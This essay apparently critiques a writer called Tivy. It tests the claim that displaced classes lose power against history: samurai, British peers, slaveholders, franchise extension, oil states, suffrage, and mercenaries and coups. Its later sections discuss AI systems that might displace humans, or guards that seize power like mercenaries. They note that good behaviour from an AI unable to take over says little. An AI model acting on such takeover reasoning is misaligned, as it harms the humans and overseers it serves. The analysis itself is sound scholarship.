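The premise closely resembles a theory in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) by the American political writer James Burnham, although Tivy's essay does not name him. Burnham defined a ruling class as a group that controls access to the means of production and gets preferential treatment when the products are shared out. He argued that such a group cannot stay in place once other people direct production. In his example of a car company, the plant superintendents organise the materials, machines and labour, while most stockholders only receive dividends. Because capitalists no longer ran their own factories, Burnham thought managers would replace them as rulers by controlling states that owned all the major industries. He expected this to be complete about fifty years after the First World War, perhaps sooner.

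His precedent was the fall of the feudal lords. Merchants took over one part of the economy after another while the lords still controlled politics and the schools. They could do this because feudal society gave them enough rights to hire, lend and make contracts. By the time the lords noticed the threat and fought back, they had almost lost. The merchants did little of the fighting themselves and instead paid mercenaries, who could beat knights once they had gunpowder. This seems to conflict with Tivy's third premise, since the merchants ended up in charge.

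Tivy leaves out Burnham's qualification that some lords became capitalists by farming their land commercially or digging mines on it. Many others died in the wars, and other families sank into poverty, but a ruling class could disappear while some of its families joined the next one.

George Orwell replied in a 1946 essay, *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*. He listed Burnham's forecasts that Germany would win the war, that it would not attack the Soviet Union before beating Britain, and that the Soviet Union would break up. By the winter of 1944–45, with the Red Army advancing, Burnham thought the Soviet Union was close to conquering all of Eurasia. Each time he had predicted that whoever was winning would keep winning. Orwell attributed this to worship of power, which he thought also leads people to expect change to come faster and more completely than it does.

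Orwell thought Burnham overrated force as well. Burnham held that only power can restrain power, and he took the strength of Hitler's regime as a sign that it would last. But German rule in occupied Europe aroused so much hatred that getting rid of the Germans was soon reason enough to fight, and within five years the regime had destroyed itself.

Burnham's larger forecast also did badly. Fifty years after the First World War, private owners still held most American industry. Russia, which he considered the most advanced managerial society, sold off much of its state industry in the 1990s, and many of the managers became owners. Orwell made the same mistake when he called capitalism "obviously doomed" in the same essay. Burnham was right that the people who run large firms seldom own them. Yet eighty-five years later, shareholders still collect dividends from companies they do nothing to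 run, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a class can't outlive its function.

Orwell's objection to extrapolation hardly applies to Tivy, who allows that AI research might stagnate for another twenty years and asks what would follow if it succeeded. The objection about force is harder for Tivy to dismiss, because Premise 4 assumes that people who can get rid of a useless class eventually will, and they may have reasons not to.

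### The bureaucracies of the world wars

Tivy's own example, that the wartime bureaucracies became the new regimes whichever side won, is only partly right. Japan after 1945 fits fairly well. The American occupiers abolished the army and navy but governed through the existing ministries, and many of the officials who had planned the war economy later planned the recovery. Nobusuke Kishi, who had helped run the wartime munitions ministry, became prime minister in 1957. In West Germany, a 1951 law let most of the civil servants the Allies had dismissed return to government service.

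The countries that won the Second World War fit the pattern less well. Within three months of Japan's surrender, President Truman closed the War Production Board, which had directed American industry since 1942. British voters removed Winston Churchill's government in July 1945, and the civil servants who had run the war economy went to work for the newly elected ministers. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union both before and after the war.

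Tivy is right that wartime administration had a permanent effect, because peacetime government in Britain and America stayed much larger than before the wars. But politicians kept the final say, including the power to close an office and dismiss its staff. Orwell mentions a similar objection from Burnham's early critics, who said that party chiefs, not factory managers, held the real power even in Soviet Russia. AI systems that ran a future war might end up like the War Production Board or like Kishi, and Tivy gives no reason to rule out the first.

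### The samurai

Japan's samurai are a much better case for the premise. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, they and their families made up 5 or 6% of the population. They had a near monopoly on military service and drew hereditary stipends for it, although the country had been mostly at peace for over two centuries. Western warships arrived in 1853, and the men who overthrew the shogun in 1868 wanted an army that could resist the Western powers.

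In January 1873 the new government introduced conscription, which drafted peasants' sons and ended the samurai's monopoly on military service. In 1876 it banned most samurai from wearing swords and converted samurai stipends, which had been taking a large share of its revenue, into bonds. Many lower-ranking families could not live on the interest. The next year Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution, headed a rebellion of tens of thousands of samurai from the south-west. The government's largely conscript army defeated them by September, and Saigō died in the last battle.

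This supports Tivy's point about war, or at least about the fear of it. A government expecting to face Western armies could not afford to pay a large class for skills it no longer wanted. Conscription also shows that the replacements do not have to be individually better than the people they replace. Peasants with a few months' training were not swordsmen, but there were a great many of them, and they could all learn to fire a rifle.

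However, the government that abolished the samurai's privileges was led mostly by samurai from the middle and lower ranks of the class. Yamagata Aritomo, who built the conscript army, was born into a low-ranking samurai family and later served twice as prime minister. For decades afterwards, former samurai filled a large share of posts in the civil service, the police, the officer corps and the schools. They could read and administer, and they often knew the people who were hiring.

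### The hereditary peers

Britain's hereditary peers gradually lost their functions but kept their offices for longer. The army stopped selling officers' commissions in 1871, and elected county councils took over most local administration from landowning magistrates in 1889. But the peers could still veto legislation in the House of Lords. In 1909 they vetoed a budget that taxed land, and the government responded with a bill to end the veto. The Lords passed the bill in August 1911, by 131 votes to 114, after ministers threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers to outvote the existing ones. From then on, the Lords could delay most bills for two years but not stop them.

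The hereditary peers kept their seats for much longer. In 1999 Tony Blair's government removed most of the 750 or so but let 92 stay temporarily to avoid a revolt, as Telemundo Nebraska recounts in *Lords a-leaving*. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* became law on 18 March and, from 29 April, ended the remaining hereditary peers' right to sit.

Even then, some of them stayed. According to the House of Lords Library, 85 hereditary peers had seats in March, and 29 of them have since received life peerages, which let them keep sitting. The Conservative opposition had argued that it relied on their experience on its front bench and in committees, and the government agreed to an allotment of new peerages as it got the bill through. In Khan's terms, the peers still had some holding power because they could obstruct the government's legislation. Those who were useful to their party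 also had a better chance of staying, which is roughly what Tivy would predict.

So "always" is nearly right about office. Public Sector Executive, a British trade magazine, reports that Lesotho's Senate is now the only major chamber in the world with hereditary members. But hereditary peers kept their seats for 115 years after the House of Lords lost its veto, and a premise that allows that much time is very hard to refute. War didn't speed up the change, since the peers sat through both world wars and the governments that cut their powers and removed them did so in peacetime.

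Their wealth, by contrast, fell and then partly recovered. Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, gathered all the available probate records of peers, which show what each left at death. The average in today's money was over £20 million early in the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the researchers' summary in The Conversation, *The British aristocracy*. That was enough to keep the average peer in the richest 1%.

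The true fortunes were probably larger, because these records leave out wealth held in trusts. But Bond and Morton found that businessmen with new peerages were much richer than the old landed families, and their wealth hid some of the decline between the wars. Peers' estates have also only returned to their Victorian value in real terms, while the country has become far richer.

British peers seem to have lost money mainly because large fortunes shrank during the century, and less because they had lost their function. In a later article, *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy* (Bond and Morton, 2024), the same researchers found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland, and peers' share of the country's wealth fell along with that of the rich in general. These findings count against the older view that aristocrats caused their own decline by living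 grandly off their land and looking down on trade. That view would have supported premise 4.

### The former slaveholders

When slaveholders in the American South lost the Civil War, they also lost much of their wealth. Enslaved people made up about half of all Southern wealth before the war, according to a 2019 working paper by Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, and owners outside the District of Columbia received no compensation for emancipation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

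In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), the same three economists, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, asked whether the loss lasted. They followed white Southern men from the 1860 census to the 1870 one, their sons to 1900 and their grandsons to 1940. They matched people across censuses by name, age and state of birth, and used the 1860 census of slaveholders to find how many people each man had owned. They compared men who had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. A man who had owned ten people and little land should have lost more than an equally rich neighbour who had owned one person and a lot of land.

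Large slaveholders lost more wealth after emancipation than equally rich men who had owned fewer people, but their descendants mostly caught up. The online appendix by Ager and colleagues gives estimates for about 22,000 slaveholders. In 1870, men who had owned four or five people were about 19% poorer than men who had been equally rich but had owned one person, and those who had owned nine to seventeen were about 33% poorer. By 1900, the sons of the first group had caught up completely, and the sons of the second were about 7% behind. In 1940, the grandsons in both groups had no detectable gap.

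The census no longer recorded wealth by 1900, so the figures for sons are estimates based on their occupation and where they lived. These estimates can't distinguish a ruined farmer from a prosperous one in the same county. But when Ager and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to the fathers in 1870, it showed their losses, so it would probably have shown a large gap among the sons too.

The recovery was also measured against other white Southerners, so the slaveholding families regained their place near the top of a poorer region. In 1870 even Southerners who were unlikely to have owned slaves had at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the South's loss relative to the North remained among the sons in 1900, and about a tenth among the grandsons in 1940.

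Ager and colleagues think connections explain the recovery of slaveholders' sons better than talent does, though they admit they cannot isolate the exact cause. The sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less than their own. They also recovered in towns, where the comparison families included merchants and manufacturers who were presumably just as enterprising, and in counties that grew little cotton, where experience of running a plantation would have been less useful.

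The victors' restraint must have mattered too. By 1866 the chance to redistribute the planters' land had passed, and most planters kept it. The Fourteenth Amendment barred many former Confederates from office in 1868, but Congress lifted the ban for most of them in 1872. Planters also lobbied for laws that restricted the movement of freed people, and enlisted the Ku Klux Klan to terrorise them. *Slaveholder ancestry and current net worth of members of the United States Congress* (2024) adds sharecropping, convict leasing and the denial of the vote to the ways slaveholders recovered.

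So this class got much of its position back within a generation, even though it had just shown that it could not enforce that position. The federal government could have prevented this but lost the will, and freed people suffered for it. Premise 4 leaves out the possibility that the stronger party stops caring.

### What decided how much they lost

The Russian nobility fared far worse than any of these classes. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land the day after they seized power in 1917, and abolished noble titles within a few weeks. Over the next few years, many nobles fled abroad or died in the civil war and the terror, and those who stayed faced discrimination and arrest for decades.

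| | Office | Wealth | Status | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai | Lost their military monopoly in 1873, but many became officials | Lost their stipends in 1876 | Lost the right to wear swords in 1876 | Thousands died in the 1877 rebellion |
| British hereditary peers | Lost the veto in 1911, most seats in 1999 and the rest in 2026 | Fell by about three-quarters, then largely recovered | Still have their titles | Not at risk |
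| Former slaveholders | Many barred in 1868, most readmitted in 1872 | Fell sharply by 1870; sons had nearly recovered by 1900 | Kept their elite connections | Many died in the war, few for having owned slaves |
| Russian nobles | Lost in 1917 | Lost from 1917 | Lost their titles in 1917 | Many died or fled within a few years |

Office was the least secure of the four. Every class lost at least some of it, though the slaveholders soon got it back. The classes often regained their wealth, and large-scale killing followed only where the new rulers treated the old class as an enemy to be destroyed. The samurai and the Russian nobles seem to have fared differently mostly because of who replaced them and what those people believed, and less because the samurai were of little use as warriors or because peasants wanted the nobles' land.

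Cost also mattered. The samurai's stipends were a heavy burden on a government that was trying to build railways and an army, while a few dozen earls in the House of Lords cost the British Treasury very little. Tivy calls humans an expensive class, but how expensive they would seem would depend on how rich the AI economy became and what other uses the AI systems, or their owners, had for the money.

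### Where the comparison with AI weakens

These precedents are less reassuring for humans than they look. Displaced elites mostly got by because they joined the people who replaced them or were useful to them. A samurai without a stipend could still keep accounts and command men, and the new state needed people who could do both. If AI systems were better in practice at nearly everything, humans would have very little to offer them, apart from jobs where people specifically want another person.

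Elites also had relatives and friends among the people who displaced them. Planters' sons could marry into wealthy families, and British manufacturers who might have wanted the aristocracy gone accepted peerages and joined it. An AI system can't marry into a human family and probably wouldn't want a title, so any regard it had for people would have to come from its training. An old elite's successors also needed the same food, water and air as the elite did, so even the harshest of them had a reason to keep the country habitable.

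The comparison with the samurai fits better if some humans stay in charge with the help of obedient AI that they own. They would have relatives and former colleagues among the people who had lost their function, as Japan's new leaders had among the samurai. But the samurai were about a twentieth of the population, and the new state still couldn't find positions for them all. The AI's owners might have to provide for nearly everyone, most of them strangers.

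## Whether ordinary people's political rights depend on being needed

Samurai, peers and slaveholders were small groups with privileges to lose, but most people's ancestors had none, and two hundred years ago hardly anyone could vote. One explanation for the spread of political rights is that rulers came to need ordinary people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and to fear them as rebels. If that is the whole explanation, AI that did the fighting and the work and generated the revenue would remove the reason for mass political rights, and premise 4 would apply to nearly everyone.

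### Votes to prevent a revolution

A government that lets poor people vote can expect them to vote for taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that European elites extended the vote anyway because they feared revolution and could not prevent it just by offering money. Poor people can revolt only occasionally, when they are both angry and organised. Elites can raise benefits at such times, but everyone knows they can cut them once the danger has passed. Extending the vote eases the commitment problem because a vote is harder to take back, so it works as a promise of future benefits.

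As an invented example of how the model works, suppose the poor are 80% of the population and earn 25 a year each, while the rich earn 400 each, so the average is 100. Nobody can collect a tax above 40%, because people would then move their work out of the taxed economy. A democracy would set the tax at 40% and share the proceeds equally, leaving each poor person with 55. A revolution would destroy 60% of the economy and give the poor all of the rest, so each would get 50.

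The poor therefore prefer democracy to revolution, and revolution to their present 25. The elite could keep power and offer the full 55 only in years when revolt is possible. If q is the chance of such a year, and people value each year 10% less than the one before it, the offer is worth the same to a poor person as a steady income of

55 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 30.

If revolt is possible in one year out of four, the offer is worth about 35. The poor would rather revolt, so the rich extend the vote, which leaves each rich person with 280 instead of nothing. The offer would be worth 50, enough to prevent a revolution without extending the vote, only if revolt were possible in more than about four years out of five.

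People who could revolt almost any year are therefore less likely to get the vote, because the constant threat of revolt already forces their rulers to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under Bismarck but did not let its parliament appoint ministers.

If machines could put down any revolt, the elite in this model would concede neither money nor votes. But most adults already have the vote, and the model can't be used to predict whether they would keep it, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it back. They defend this assumption by pointing out that it is hard to shut people out of politics once they have votes and parties, but obedient machines might make this much easier.

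There is good historical evidence that fear played a part. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, said that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Acemoglu and Robinson object to the rival explanation that elites came to believe in equality. They argue that Rousseau and Paine had readers all over Europe early in the nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democratic generations after Britain began to reform, amid the unrest at the end of the First World War.

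The Swing riots in the English countryside provide a more exact test. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers burned hayricks and smashed threshing machines. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301, and Grey obtained a new election that was in effect a referendum on it. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many happened within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then compared these counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform.

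Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points, allowing for how the constituency had voted before. Across England their share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and on this estimate the riots account for about five of those fourteen points. Riots might have been more common where people already leaned towards reform, so Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's distance by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, from which the rioting spread along the main roads. That distance predicts how many riots a place had but should have had little to do with local politics. These estimates, and others that compared similar constituencies with and without riots, were two to five times as large. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

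These results support the theory, but the unrest that helped to widen the franchise did not win the rioters the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and farm labourers were not among the new voters. Aidt and Franck think that existing voters feared the labourers as possible allies of discontented people higher up the social scale, who did get the vote.

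Aidt and Franck also stress that the election was only one of five hurdles, and that the riots do not explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. They think Parliament would have reformed itself eventually, though not in 1832. Their later article, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), examines how members of parliament voted on the bill in March 1831. Peaceful campaigning, mass support and political advantage all had an important influence. Violent unrest in towns had some effect, but rural unrest had none. Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote when revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made revolution at home seem more likely.

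Workers could also put pressure on a government without threatening to overthrow it. In April 1893 Belgian workers went on a general strike, and within days parliament gave all adult men a vote, though it gave richer and better-educated men two or three. A strike works only if nobody else can do the strikers' jobs, so AI that could run the mines and railways would end that kind of leverage even if it were never used as a weapon.

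### Votes for soldiers

Before railways, an army had to feed itself largely from the land it marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. Railways could carry the men and their food. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012; final version 2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured how much difference this made, using figures on army size for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They analysed the 443 cases in which one of these powers was at war in a given year.

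After 1859, when France first moved troops by rail on a large scale, wartime armies were on average about two million men larger. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, more than doubling its eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles were becoming available, that share fell by 2 points. The French Revolution made no measurable difference across the great powers, although many historians credit it with inventing the mass army. Universal conscription mostly came after the railways too. Austria adopted it in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874.

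The evidence on railways is fairly strong. Countries that built more track also mobilised more of their people, and expecting war does not seem to have led governments to build more track. The evidence on missiles is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and Onorato and colleagues could not rule out that countries bought missiles because they had already decided to shrink their armies.

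Their study concerns armies and does not measure voting rights. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) connect the two with a theory that a conscript army is effective only if the conscripts make an effort, so an oligarchy that depends on one may have to promise them something in return. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tests the connection. It looks at countries where some men still lacked the vote, from the early nineteenth century onwards, and finds 47 cases in which a country extended the vote to poorer men.

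| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

These are the estimated chances that a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year. Britain fits the pattern. It introduced conscription in 1916 and dropped the property requirement for male voters in 1918.

Ingesson and colleagues think governments were rewarding sacrifice rather than giving in to fear. If governments had feared armed men, the danger should have been greatest just after a war, when soldiers come home, and conscription should have led to other democratic reforms. Neither turned out to be true. Conscription had no effect on whether dictatorships became democracies, and it did not protect democracies from coups. The main result rests on only 47 events, though, and wars change countries in many ways at once.

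In many countries, people kept the vote after the state stopped needing them as soldiers, even if that need was why they got it. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, largely because it was sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam, and ended the draft two years later. Young Americans have now kept the vote for more than fifty years without a draft. So a need can explain why people gained a right even if the right no longer depends on it. But these countries still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and nobody has yet seen what happens when all these needs end together.

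### Bargaining over taxes

A ruler who needs money has to get it from people who can hide it, move it or refuse to hand it over. Giving them a say in how the state spends it is often easier than taking it by force. Charles I ruled England for eleven years without a parliament, but in 1640 he had to call one because he could not pay for a war against the Scots.

This explains the rights of people with property better than everyone else's. Just before the First World War, nearly eight million British men could vote, but only about a million people paid income tax. Poorer voters did pay duties on beer, tea and tobacco, but these were included in the price, which made them hard to use as a bargaining tool.

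Oil-funded governments test the theory from the other direction, since they can do without most taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were more authoritarian. The pattern held beyond the Middle East, and for other minerals but not for other commodities. Ross tested three explanations and found at least some support for each. They were that oil governments use low taxes and patronage to discourage dissent, that they can afford more police and soldiers, and that oil wealth does not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

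Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries with each other is misleading. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. They instead followed each country over time, using data that go back to 1800, and found that countries did not become less democratic over the long run as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. If anything, they became more democratic.

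In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They argued that oil's effect could not have been the same for two hundred years, because foreign companies took most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. They accepted that oil may not have harmed democracy before then, but found that since about 1980 dictatorships with a lot of oil have been much less likely to become democracies.

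This reading seems the most plausible, because the theory is about revenue that reaches the government, which excludes oil still in the ground and oil money held by a foreign company. But the claim that remains is narrower than the usual one, since it is about dictatorships that stay dictatorships and tells us little about democracies that find oil. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that sudden increases in resource income have no effect on democracies' political systems but make some autocracies harsher. *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman, 2010) found that even a large rise in income has only a minor effect where the oil industry is already established. In Latin America, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, countries with oil have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

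### The intelligence curse

If governments and companies got their income from AI instead of people's work, they would have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave the name "intelligence curse" to the idea that AI could have this effect in many countries, as oil is supposed to have had in a few. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, makes the same argument about states that get most of their revenue from taxing AI.

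The fiscal side of this is simple arithmetic. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% when capital gets 40% of income and less than 10% when capital gets 90%. A government in the latter position would have to raise most of its money elsewhere and would no longer depend on its workers for revenue.

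The Gulf states suggest that people whom the government does not need for revenue may lose political power, or never get it, without losing their welfare. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich and provide their citizens with free public healthcare and schools, but most Saudis and Omanis have no means of removing their rulers. Kuwaitis had more say than either and pay no income tax, but in May 2024 their emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. Irwin and colleagues are wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman when they write that most citizens of those countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, partly because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

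The oil evidence therefore only partly supports the intelligence curse. It gives some reason to expect that AI revenue would help existing dictatorships survive, but hardly any to expect that it would turn established democracies into dictatorships. Norway, for example, had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one.

It also matters who gets the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a political problem only when the state captured the profits. AI profits currently go mostly to private companies. If that continued, governments might depend on a few companies for their revenue and have to bargain with them, as Charles I did with his parliament. A tax on AI use, as Irwin and colleagues propose, would pay for public services but would also give the state an income that does not depend on anyone's work.

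On the other hand, oil may be too mild a comparison, because oil revenue replaces taxpayers and almost nobody else. A Gulf monarchy still needs soldiers, police officers, doctors and clerks, many of whom it hires from abroad, and a ruler can fall if they stop working. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 cut off most of the Shah's revenue and helped bring him down within months. AI that could do the drilling, policing and office work would free a ruler from needing any of these people. No oil state has been in that position, so studies of oil states can't show what would follow.

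### Women's votes and physical force

The best evidence that political rights need not depend on force comes from people who lacked it. In the decades before the First World War, opponents of women's suffrage argued that women should not vote because they could not fight. The English judge James Fitzjames Stephen had expressed the underlying idea in 1873, when he wrote that in parliamentary government people agree to test their strength by "counting heads instead of breaking heads". On this view, an election predicts who would win a civil war, and the losers accept the result because they would have lost the war anyway.

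Almroth Wright, a bacteriologist, applied this to women in *The Unexpurgated Case Against Woman Suffrage* (1913). He reasoned that when a country gives the vote to more men, its laws become harder to resist, because more strong people stand behind them. But giving the vote to any women, he wrote, "undermines the physical sanction of the laws". He predicted that sooner or later a majority made up largely of women would outvote a majority of men, who would be strong enough to ignore the result and have no reason to respect it. Wright also thought that foreign powers would despise a country that let women govern it.

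Wright's view that a vote is only as good as the voter's ability to enforce it is very close to Tivy's first two premises, in which Tivy holds the same of political settlements. Both expect the stronger party to eventually override any rights that the weaker party can't enforce. Some suffragettes had a similar view. Acemoglu and Robinson recount that Emmeline Pankhurst, whose followers cut telegraph lines and bombed a house belonging to the minister David Lloyd George, called terrorism "the only argument that parliament understands".

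When Wright wrote, women in New Zealand had already been voting for twenty years, and men there still obeyed the law. Britain gave the vote to most women over thirty in 1918 and to women on the same terms as men in 1928, when they became a majority of the electorate. Since then women have outvoted men many times. In the 2012 American presidential election, exit polls found that men preferred Mitt Romney by seven percentage points and women preferred Barack Obama by eleven. Obama won, and the men who voted against him, including many soldiers and police officers, accepted him as president.

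Switzerland is an even harder case for Wright. Swiss men all owed military service, and many kept their army rifles at home. In 1959 they voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by about the same margin. Nobody had defeated them in the meantime, and they had no revolution to fear. Many of them had apparently come to think that the old rule was unjust, or at least embarrassing.

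A defender of premise 1 can reply that women had power of another kind, because the economy depended on them. Ingesson and colleagues attribute Britain's 1918 decision to give women the vote mainly to their part in the war effort. But the act excluded women under thirty, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories, and this would be odd if the vote was a reward for that work. Acemoglu and Robinson put more weight on changing attitudes, and add that votes for women did little to shift money from the rich to the poor, so the elite had less reason to resist. Across many countries, Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and votes for women.

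A better reply is that women did not need to be able to win a war against men, because the sexes were never going to split into the two camps Wright imagined and fight one. Soldiers lived among women and had mothers, wives and daughters, and men and women disagreed about politics far less than rich and poor did. A man who rebelled against a law that women had voted for would have been fighting other men who liked the law, and often his own family.

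This reply preserves the general idea that force matters, but it requires dropping premise 1 as Tivy states it. Women held a lasting position without a material advantage over men because men had their own reasons to respect it. Humans might keep their rights in the same way if AI systems cared about humans or obeyed people who did. But AI systems have no families, so any care they had for humans would have to come from their training.

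### Retired voters

Retired people have even less of the leverage that political rights depend on in this theory. They have mostly stopped working, armies don't recruit them and they are unlikely to revolt. Yet in rich countries they vote at higher rates than young people and receive a great deal of public money. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Public pensions cost the members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, about 8% of their national income on average. For most of the time since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, and it guarantees hardly any workers a similar rise in pay.

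Pensioners are arguably living on their earlier work, since they paid taxes for forty years and many people feel they have earned a return. But they can't take that work back if the state stops paying, so they depend on others choosing to honour the debt. When Greece ran out of money after 2010, its government cut pensions repeatedly, and pensioners could do little except protest. Their position was not secure in Tivy's terms, but they kept their votes and most kept some pension, although nobody needed their labour.

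Humans in an economy run by AI would resemble a whole population in retirement. Like pensioners, they could have savings, votes and a claim based on past work, since people built the machines. But today's pensions are funded by human workers, who support them partly because their parents receive them and partly because they expect to grow old themselves. If people owned and controlled the machines, the owners would still have those motives, at least towards their own families. AI systems that controlled the economy themselves would have neither motive, since they would have no parents and would not grow old.

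## Armies, mercenaries and AI systems that guard their masters

Elected governments, like pensioners, depend on the goodwill of others. In many countries the army has obeyed unarmed politicians for generations. Tivy's third premise, which compares AI guards to mercenaries, implies that humans could not expect the same obedience from AI that works for them.

### What Machiavelli had against mercenaries

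The comparison goes back at least to Niccolò Machiavelli, who raised a citizen militia as an official in Florence and wrote *The Prince* in about 1513. He called mercenaries "useless and dangerous". He argued that a bad mercenary captain will lose the war, while a good one will seek his own greatness, either by turning on his employer or by attacking people the employer did not want to fight. He thought even less of troops borrowed from another ruler, because the prince who borrows them is ruined if they lose and becomes their captive if they win.

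Machiavelli thought mercenaries were unreliable because they stay in the field only for a small wage, which few people will die for. He advised the prince to arm his own subjects instead, although they could overthrow him at least as easily as mercenaries could. So he can't have thought that strength alone makes a guard dangerous. Tivy repeats the warning about mercenaries but leaves out Machiavelli's explanation that their motives are the problem.

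The English mercenary John Hawkwood commanded Florence's forces for years and stayed loyal until he died in 1394. Machiavelli argued that nobody could know whether Hawkwood was faithful, because he never won the kind of victory that would have put Florence at his mercy. Similarly, good behaviour by an AI system that could not have taken over is weak evidence of what it would do if it could.

### Guards who took power and guards who did not

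Machiavelli's best example was Francesco Sforza. When the duke of Milan died in 1447 without a legitimate heir, the citizens set up a republic and hired Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in September 1448, allied with them a month later and turned his army on Milan. He blockaded the city until its starving inhabitants let him in, and in 1450 he became duke.

The Mamluks of Egypt began as slaves, which makes them a closer match for Tivy's "electric slave class". Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and had instructors convert them to Islam and train them as cavalry. They served him faithfully until he died in 1249, during a crusader invasion, and then helped defeat the crusaders. His son Turanshah gave the best posts to his own followers and threatened the Mamluks. They killed him in May 1250, and Mamluk sultans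 ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

Both takeovers followed the death of a ruler whose successor had little control over the soldiers. Al-Salih had directed his guards' upbringing more completely than almost any other employer. This kept them loyal to him, but not to his son. AI systems that guarded a state would have to stay loyal through changes of government, and perhaps through changes in who owned the company that made them.

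Other hired forces served for centuries without taking power. The Varangian Guard, a force of Scandinavians and later Englishmen, protected the Byzantine emperors for more than two hundred years. It sometimes helped depose an emperor but never put one of its own men on the throne. In August 1792 hundreds of Swiss Guards died defending Louis XVI's palace after he had left it. Nepal's Gurkhas have fought for Britain since 1815. These are weak counterexamples to Tivy, though, because a few thousand foreigners could hardly have governed Constantinople or France.

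Modern national armies are a better test because they are by far the strongest force in their countries. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who was commanding the war in Korea and was more popular than Truman, and MacArthur obeyed. India and Pakistan are an even more useful comparison because they divided a single army between them in 1947. Pakistan's army has since seized power three times, while India's has never tried. Both armies could have overpowered their civilian governments, so the difference must come from something other than strength.

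### How often armies seize power

In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove a country's chief executive. They treated an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, and almost exactly half succeeded. By October 2023 their total had reached 492 attempts and 245 successes, according to VOA's *By The Numbers*.

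Coups were most common in the mid-1960s, with twelve successes each in 1963 and 1966. The Hindu, using the same data, reports only 22 attempts in the 2010s but 14 between 2020 and July 2023. Most of the recent ones were in Africa, where allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts eleven successful military takeovers between 2020 and December 2025. Powell and Thyne recorded an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that they would soon revise the data substantially. The counts also depend heavily on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a wider definition and starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies up to early 2026.

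Since 1950 the world has had roughly 150 independent countries at any one time. On Powell and Thyne's figures, an average country would have had an attempted coup about once every 23 years and a successful one about once every 45. In the 2010s the rate of attempts was closer to one every 90 years. These rates vary widely between countries, because coups increasingly happen only in the poorest ones, as Powell told VOA.

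In a typical year, about 98% of governments did not lose power to their own soldiers or officials, although nearly all of them would have lost a fight with the army. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that guards take over once they notice their strength, since generals already know that their forces could defeat the government. But the data leave out armies that get their way by threatening a coup, as Pakistan's has often done under elected governments.

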